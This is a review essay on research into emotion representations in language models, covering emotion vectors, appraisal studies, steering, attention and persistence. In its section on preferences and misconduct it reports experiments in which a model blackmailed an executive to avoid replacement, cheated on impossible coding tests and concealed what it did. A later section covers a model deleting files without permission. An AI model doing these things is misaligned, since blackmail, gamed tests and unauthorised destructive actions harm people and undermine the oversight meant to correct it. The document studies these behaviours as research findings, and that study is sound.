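Attempts to find the vectors in other models give better support to the idea that they are learned concepts. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method as closely as possible on Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Hollowell chose a version of Gemma that Google had trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant.

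As in Claude, the largest difference among Gemma's emotion vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and the second largest was roughly between activated and calm ones. The table shows how closely these differences matched people's ratings of 45 emotion words.

| Internal activity | Correlation with human valence | Correlation with human arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .81 | .66 |
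| Gemma 2 27B | .72 | .67 |
| Gemma before its first layer | .48 | .18 |

Hollowell counts valence, but not arousal, as replicated. Arousal appeared only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions. The last row of the table shows results from before the first layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, so a good part of the valence structure comes from the vocabulary alone. The arrangement's overall resemblance to human emotion is therefore little evidence of appraisal, and Anthropic did not find the arrangement surprising. The increases from .48 to .72 and from .18 to .67 suggest that processing the words in context also contributes.

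*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found emotion representations arranged by valence and arousal in three other open models. All these models learned from human writing, so the shared arrangement could reflect how people write about emotion.

Hollowell also found that the vectors are imprecise. They picked out emotional passages, but not the exact words that made the passages emotional. In a large collection of ordinary documents, the token that most strongly activated a vector was a number, punctuation mark, space or function word for 90 of the 171 emotions. The vectors also overlapped a good deal. Those for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 most activating passages, so the 171 vectors aren't 171 separate detectors. This imprecision matters less for tests such as the painkiller prompts, which compare activity at the same points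 in nearly identical texts.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the emotion vectors only partly capture how the model represents its situation, including how constrained it is, how many options remain, whether it can undo the consequences and how likely someone is to be watching. People tend to describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would partly line up with these features. Measurements along the 171 vectors would miss any feature at right angles to all of them.

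Peiris draws on Anthropic's April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model struggled and less active once the model settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks this is anomalous if the vectors reflect emotions, because the model had achieved nothing, but natural if they reflect the change from being stuck to having a way forward.

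But appraisal theory would predict the same thing, since a mistaken appraisal has the same effect as a correct one. Students who don't notice their mistake also hand in the exam feeling satisfied. Several of Peiris's features also resemble appraisal checks. Having few options is close to low power, and being unable to undo something bears on how urgent it is to act. If the hypothesis is right, the emotion vectors would be less important than Anthropic suggests, but the model would still be interpreting situations, perhaps in more detail than the vectors represent.

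To test the hypothesis, Peiris proposes comparing the emotion vectors with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many separate features without researchers choosing the concepts beforehand. Anthropic used this tool to study episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, but did not report the emotion vectors' activity in those episodes. If the vectors barely changed while features related to concealment were strongly active, they would not capture something important. The emotional interpretation would be more plausible if the two rose and fell together.

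If emotion vectors stayed flat while a model hid something, that would show they can miss important behaviour, which is Peiris's main practical concern. It would be weaker evidence about what the vectors represent, because people can also hide things calmly. Peiris argues against another defence, that different kinds of misbehaviour involve different emotions, because it would make the emotional hypothesis hard to refute.

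The proposal also includes measuring the angles between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature related to unsafe code, and the nearest emotion vectors had a cosine of about .13 with it. A single vector at that angle accounts for under 2% of the feature (.13 squared), though many vectors together could account for more. The overlap is still probably not chance, since two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around .014.

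Peiris also suggests checking whether features of the situation become active before or at the same time as the "desperate" vector when the model fails at a task. If they do, Peiris would take desperation to be a by-product of the situation rather than a cause of what the model does next. But appraisal theory also expects a person to register that they are stuck before becoming desperate, so finding the situational features active first would fit both accounts. Changing the vector while holding those features fixed would be more informative.

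### Looking for appraisals

If a model interprets situations as people do, it should represent appraisals as well as emotions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) tested this with 6,800 short descriptions of events, whose writers had rated their own emotions and appraisals. The language models had to infer each writer's emotion. Probes, simple statistical models trained on the language models' internal activity, could recover both the appraisals and the emotions.

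In a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers then changed the appraisals directly. They separated each appraisal's direction from the others and added it to the model's activity in a middle layer. Increasing pleasantness led the model to infer joy and pride more often. Increasing someone else's responsibility led to more anger, and decreasing it led to more guilt. Making the same changes in early layers had no sensible effect, and making them in late layers had no effect. Human studies have found the same pattern of emotions, but researchers can rarely manipulate one appraisal this cleanly in people. Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals might only be correlated with emotions in the model, or that the emotion might come first.

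Such descriptions often contain emotion words, which a model could use as a shortcut. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) avoided these words by writing 96 scenes that convey emotion only through events and behaviour. In one, a table is set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn beside a photograph. In six open models, probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. The probes also gave low scores to 24 neutral scenes that were just as vivid, so they weren't simply detecting vivid writing.

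The models were slightly worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed when it contained no emotion words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores fell from almost 1 to between .93 and .99, with the largest falls in the smallest models. The models detected that a scene was emotional within the first 40% of their layers, but identified the specific emotion best in later layers. Keeman compares this order with appraisal, in which people judge whether something matters before working out what it means. But the order could instead arise because a yes-or-no question is easier than an eight-way choice. Keeman also wrote all the scenes alone, and a test of whether the models grouped them by emotion rather than topic had too little data to be conclusive.

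### Which appraisals models get wrong

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, asked four models about people who had agreed to cooperate and might then betray each other. In 52% to 58% of cases, the models picked the emotion that appraisal theory predicts, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six options. Their ratings of each emotion's intensity depended on the outcome and on whether the person thought it was unfair, but hardly on who was responsible. Some models rated anger high whenever the text mentioned unfairness, whatever had happened. Most of these models were small, and all are now old.

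*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of newer models. This is the same James Gross who, with Goldenberg, doubts that Claude has functional emotions. A thousand people described a real event from their lives, explained how they had appraised it, and rated their appraisals and emotions. For each of 500 of these stories, five other people read the story and guessed the writer's answers. The table compares these observers with three of the six models. A perfect score is 0 for appraisals and 1 for emotions.

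| Who guessed | Error on appraisals | Match on negative emotions | Match on positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | .389 | .564 | .615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .357 | .639 | .490 |
| GPT-5.2 | .365 | .630 | .556 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .395 | .601 | .450 |

The best models guessed a writer's appraisals slightly better than other people did. They were best at judging whether an event mattered to the writer. They were worst at judging who was responsible, how much control the writer had and how certain things were, which are the appraisals that separate one unpleasant emotion from another. The models guessed appraisals better after reading the writer's own explanation, but most guessed worse after reading an explanation they had generated themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can name the right emotion without reasoning through the appraisals that lead to it.

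They also tested whether models could reproduce the disagreements among each story's five observers. Four models answered repeatedly, sometimes after reading a profile of an observer's background and personality. The models were poor at identifying which appraisals people would disagree about, and the profiles helped little. This is a better version of the objection from consistency, because it concerns differences in how people interpret the same event rather than in their brain activity. But a short profile may leave out most of what makes one person's interpretation differ from another's, and a human given only that profile might do no better.

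### Significance for whom

In all these appraisal studies, a model worked out what an event meant to someone else. People do this too. For example, a novelist can understand a character's terror without being in danger. Appraisal theory, by contrast, is about what a situation means for one's own concerns.

Anthropic looked for emotion representations specific to the Assistant and found none. It found that the model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. These stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with two generic characters. The researchers suggest this is because a language model first learns to write as anyone and only later learns to play one character.

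The vectors respond to the Assistant's circumstances. During a long programming task, the "desperate" vector became more active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. But a story about a character running out of time might activate the same vector. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that evidence of the system's own emotion would have to track the system's history and circumstances in a way that human emotion concepts don't fully explain.

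A study by Han and others, which Hollowell describes, comes closer to providing this. They trained models with rewards, derived a direction from the reward, and compared it with the valence of emotion vectors built by Anthropic's method. The two shared about 95% of their variation. Models may therefore represent how well they are doing on the same scale they use for good and bad events in stories. If so, a model could use the same vectors for every character and still appraise things for itself. But this result concerns only valence, which isn't enough to distinguish fear from anger.

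A more decisive experiment would give a model a goal that people don't share. For example, researchers could train a model to seek out tedious data entry and avoid praise, then offer it each. If its "happy" vector activated in response to the praise, the vector would be reflecting what usually pleases people. If the vector activated in response to the data entry, even when the prompt didn't mention the goal, the model would be evaluating the offer against its own concerns.

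Goldenberg and Gross's standard, as worded, requires only interpreting situations in context, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this to a considerable degree. No one has proven that it also appraises situations for itself.

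## Whether a language model's emotion representations reorganise its processing

Goldenberg and Gross set a stricter requirement for their second function. They write that a system must show "sustained, multi-system reorganization of processing" to have emotions, meaning interpretable changes in attention, processing speed, and the type and likelihood of its responses. They don't require the system to be made of any particular material, so a frightened crowd can qualify, but they conclude that Claude does not.

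It is hard to tell how firmly *What Emotions Do* concludes that Claude's emotion representations don't reorganise its processing. The abstract and the text both call the evidence mixed, but the text's next sentence flatly denies that the representations reorganise processing, narrow attention, accelerate decisions or shift motivation. The only source cited on language models is Anthropic's paper, which, as *What Emotions Do* points out, concentrates on what Claude produces. Anthropic did measure preferences and look for a lasting emotional state, but its main experiments didn't test whether emotion vectors change the breadth of Claude's attention or how long it deliberates. Anthropic's paper therefore doesn't show whether either of these changes.

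### What a fixed network can still change

Goldenberg and Gross also argue from the model's architecture. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. Every pass uses the same layers in the same order with the same trained weights, whatever the text is about. They conclude that an emotion representation affects the output only in the way any other feature of the context does.

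The premise is right, but a fixed structure doesn't imply fixed processing. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The model scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into shares:

share of attention on a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

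Suppose three earlier words have attention scores of 2, 1 and 1. The first gets 58% of the attention and the others get 21% each. If a representation of fear adds 1 to the first score, the shares become 79% and about 11% each. This narrows attention without changing the calculation the network runs, just as a few seconds of fright hardly change a brain's wiring.

The calculation shows only that narrowing is possible. The comparison with other features of the context is a better argument than the one about structure, because the word "invoice" can also shift attention. If other representations have all the same effects, reorganising processing isn't a distinctive function of emotion representations. Experiments therefore need to compare emotion vectors with other vectors of the same strength.

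### Preferences and misconduct

Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converting the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of .71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−.74).

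The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activity while it processed the names of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after the first change and 15% after the second. The more positively a vector had originally correlated with preference, the more steering with it tended to raise scores (a correlation of .85 across 35 vectors).

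This is good evidence that the vectors affect choice, but not that they change motivation. The researchers applied the vectors to the words that named an activity, so they may have made the activity look better or worse, which is closer to an appraisal. A change in motivation would be more like a frightened person losing interest in dinner when nothing about the dinner has changed.

Steering the model throughout a task comes closer to inducing a state. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's AI system that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, used because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test, blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm"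 reduced it to 0%. Goldenberg and Gross attribute the 72% to adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" together, but Anthropic made these changes separately.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so more unpleasant emotion did not always produce more of it. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail and left the model with few moral reservations. Anger increased blackmail up to a point, but at high strength the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

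Anthropic also gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As the researchers moved from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the model went from cheating in about 5% of runs to about 70%. In a task about adding up lists, the model's writing stayed composed when adding "desperate" made it cheat. When the researchers subtracted "calm", it cheated while writing things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A model's behaviour can evidently change without a matching change in the emotion it expresses, as a person's can.

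These results meet the criterion about the type and likelihood of responses. Goldenberg and Gross ask for more than a shift in the probability of the next token, but everything a language model writes comes from such shifts. To count as reorganisation, a single state would have to change several kinds of processing in related ways.

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at more kinds of processing in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by steering valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control) separately. Performance often followed an inverted U, peaking at moderate levels. Slightly negative valence cut the rate of unsafe answers by 52.7% compared with a neutral setting. In an agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and acting, moderately high arousal reduced plan revisions by 46.0%. The acting module changed least.

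General damage from strong steering is unlikely to explain the whole inverted U, because performance on a logic test varied 70.9% less when the researchers steered randomly chosen features instead. But a random set of features may not represent anything meaningful, so this control doesn't show that emotion has effects that other meaningful concepts lack. The steering also acted on the language model underlying the whole agent, so changes in several modules don't show that a state spread from one to another.

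### Attention to emotional words

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 200 messages from people describing emotional events and directly measured where the model's attention went as it wrote each reply. Per token, emotional tokens received 1.89 times as much attention as the other tokens in the same message. The researchers identified emotional tokens by how closely the model's activity matched the direction for the relevant emotion, rather than from a list of words.

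The whole message received 5.8% of the model's attention, while instructions and formatting received 44.7% and the marker that opens the text received 34.8%. If a third of a message's tokens were emotional, they would get about half of the message's share but under 3% of the model's total attention.

The figure of 1.89 measures how the model divided its attention. It doesn't show that attention narrowed, since a calm reader also dwells on "tornado" more than on "last week". To show narrowing, researchers would have to give the model the same text while it was in two different states and find that it took in less of the surrounding detail in one of them. The study also didn't compare emotional words with equally informative neutral ones, such as the name of an illness. Bollepally and colleagues treat attention as a measure of allocation and say that an intervention would be needed to establish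 its effect on the reply.

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, came closer to measuring breadth. They had language models answer factual questions about passages with different emotional tones, and measured how widely the models' attention spread over each passage. Attention was diffuse for excitement and anger, and tightly focused for sadness and disgust. For fear it was in between and irregular, which doesn't fit Goldenberg and Gross's account of fear. A classifier using only the attention measures identified a passage's emotion 86% of the time.

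But the measurements concern the tone of a text, not a state of the model. Angry passages may also differ from sad ones in sentence structure or in the distance between related words, and either could affect how attention spreads. Steering the model while it reads the same passage each time would remove this problem. Researchers would also need to choose the right prediction to test, since the evidence that emotion narrows attention in people is weak. If a model's attention didn't narrow, it might match how people respond better than Goldenberg and Gross's description does.

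### Stopping to think

An emotion could change how many forward passes a model makes before it acts. It can't speed up a single pass, because every pass takes about the same amount of computation. Many models can write out reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often they do so, or how much they write.

Anthropic describes an experiment of this kind in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers collected records of coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each record off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there, with and without steering.

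| Vectors added | Pauses to think | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Fewer | More |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. Vectors for pleasant emotions were more active before destructive actions than before pauses to think. This is the best evidence that emotion representations change how a model reaches a decision, not only which decision it reaches. However, Anthropic measured whether the model paused to think, not how long it thought or how much evidence it needed.

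Paranoia made the model more deliberate, which seems to contradict the claim that fear accelerates decisions. But people also hesitate when a threat is ambiguous, so the result isn't obviously unlike human fear. The last row of the table is a bigger problem because, as Peiris points out, the vectors for paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect, even though paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a trait. Perhaps both make the model treat a situation as risky, in which case emotion is only one of several ways to make it more deliberate.

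The results are also hard to reconcile with those from Sonnet 4.5. Calm made that model less likely to blackmail and cheat, whereas "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more likely to destroy things. The models and tasks differed, and a relaxed person might be less likely to blackmail someone but more likely to delete a file without checking. That explanation is plausible, but nobody predicted the pattern, and Anthropic called it somewhat unexpected.

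Models also show signs of hurrying. *Lost in Context* (2026) studied what it calls context anxiety, in which a model's written reasoning includes anxious remarks about its context, the text it has to work with. On two kinds of puzzle, reasoning with such remarks ended sooner and led to correct answers less often. This looks like a lower decision threshold, but the finding is only a correlation. Harder puzzles could have produced both the remarks and the failures, and an anxious remark isn't a measurement of the model's internal activity.

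### A state that the model can look up

Anthropic looked for a lasting emotional state in Sonnet 4.5 by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions. In some dialogues, the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On new, similar dialogues, the classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training dialogues, and did not count its results as evidence of a lasting state.

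They suggested that such a state, if there is one, might be stored in the model's record of earlier text, called the KV cache. As a model reads, each layer saves two sets of numbers for every token. The key lets later tokens find that token, and the value is the information it passes on. A model that relied on this record would be like someone who doesn't stay angry but keeps checking a diary where they wrote that they were. If they checked it whenever it mattered, they might act much as an angry person would.

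Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a past state can affect a later choice in this way. A model wrote several short passages about being in each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then had it reread the whole conversation, adding a pleasant or unpleasant vector only during the passages about one zone. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The visible words were the same in every condition, so any effect on the choice could only come through the cache.

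The more pleasant the steering, the more the model favoured that zone, and unpleasant steering had the opposite effect. The pattern was clear in five of seven open models. It reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid. Random vectors had much smaller effects, and in those five models so did vectors for non-emotional contrasts such as large and small. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so the steering hadn't just disrupted their memory.

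This is strong evidence that valence can outlast the intervention that caused it, but it is less clear whether this amounts to a lasting emotion. In three of the models, Berg and Kaiser changed the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya. Steering the model during Maya's visits moved its own choice about as much as steering it during its own visits had. In another version, steering changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have stored the valence as a fact about the place, not as a mood of its own. People can likewise learn to dislike a place where they felt bad without still feeling bad when they choose where to go.

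In a further experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model a tool that cancelled any active steering, which they had described only as an "adjustment". The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, 21% under weaker unpleasant steering, 7% under random vectors, and 4% to 5% under pleasant steering. This resembles an animal working to escape an unpleasant state. But the steering also changed what the model wrote, so the model may have been reacting to its own gloomy text.

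An emotion should also end when the situation resolves. During one of the impossible coding tasks, Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" vector became more active with each failed test, then less active once the model found a way to cheat. This pattern resembled an emotional episode, but each failure could have activated the vector separately. Inserting neutral text between the failures would show whether anything carried over from one to the next.

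### How the model fares under other accounts

The same evidence would lead to different conclusions under other theories, and the most favourable would come from the cross-species criteria that Anderson and Adolphs proposed. Steering has graded effects, pleasant and unpleasant vectors have opposite effects, and the influence on choice outlasts the steering, which fits three of the four criteria. The fourth, generalisation, requires the state to affect how the model deals with unrelated things, and a preference between two zones doesn't show that. The criteria also concern states that events produce, whereas the researchers imposed most of these states on the models.

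A language model is unlikely to meet Scherer's full definition of emotion, since it has no heart or hormones and nobody has shown that it feels. It could still pass a more limited test based on his theory: whether changing one appraisal, such as the model's appraisal of its own power, alters its attention, deliberation and choices in the order the theory predicts. So far, researchers have shown that changing appraisals alters which emotion a small model attributes to someone else.

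Constructionists might be least troubled by the objection that Claude's emotion vectors are only learned concepts, because they think such concepts help create emotions. But Claude has no body that it could use these concepts to interpret and regulate, so on most versions of the theory it has only some of what an emotion requires.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* accepts that steering shows the vectors have effects, but says it has not yet shown a "coordinated modulation of appraisal, attention, memory and action readiness". It requires body-like regulation, continuity over time and a self-model for a stable emotional character, but not for every emotional state. William James's theory is stricter because it requires the perception of bodily changes for any emotion, and a language model has none to perceive.

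If emotion requires conscious feeling, none of these experiments can establish whether language models have emotions. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of a system's organisation on which consciousness might depend, from its behaviour to its relationship with its surroundings. Their estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious ranged from below .01 to about .8 under different assumptions. They present this spread as a measure of how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, not as an established range of probabilities.

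### An experiment that could meet the standard

Steering shows what an emotion representation can do, but not what it does when an event activates it. A better test would present an event and then remove the representation it activates. This test is easier to run in a model than in a brain because researchers can inspect every component of a model, as Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* notes.

Suppose a model is working through a long series of office tasks when researchers send it a message reporting that an intruder is deleting files from the company's server. In the comparison condition, a message of the same length reports that a colleague is tidying up the files. The model then does three tasks unrelated to the server. It reads a building inspection report, decides whether an email is fraudulent, and chooses between a safe and a risky investment with stated odds. The researchers measure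 how much of its attention goes to hazards in the report, how much it writes before judging the email, and how often it chooses the risky investment.

They then repeat the frightening condition with every word of the message unchanged, but remove the "afraid" component from the model's stored record of it. As a control, they remove an equally strong non-emotional component instead. A second control would remove the component for a trait such as "cautious". The table shows invented results that would meet the standard.

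| Condition | Attention to hazards | Tokens before deciding | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 20% | 400 | 50% |
| Frightening message | 30% | 250 | 30% |
| Frightening message, "afraid" removed | 22% | 380 | 47% |
| Frightening message, non-emotional component removed | 30% | 255 | 31% |

The researchers would have to predict the direction of each change beforehand, and use obvious frauds if they expected fear to speed up the decision. They should check that the model can still repeat the message after the removal. To test persistence, they could put different amounts of neutral work between the message and the three tasks. The changes should last through some of that work but fade after a message that the intruder has gone.

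The result would count against emotional reorganisation if the frightening message changed all three measures but removing "afraid" restored none of them, because something else in the model's representation of the situation would then be causing the changes. The result would also count against emotional reorganisation if removing "cautious" or the non-emotional component restored all three measures as well as removing "afraid" did, because the changes would not depend specifically on emotion. If the frightening message altered only the tone of the model's replies, that would give Goldenberg and Gross's denial the measured support it now lacks, at least for that model and that kind of fear.
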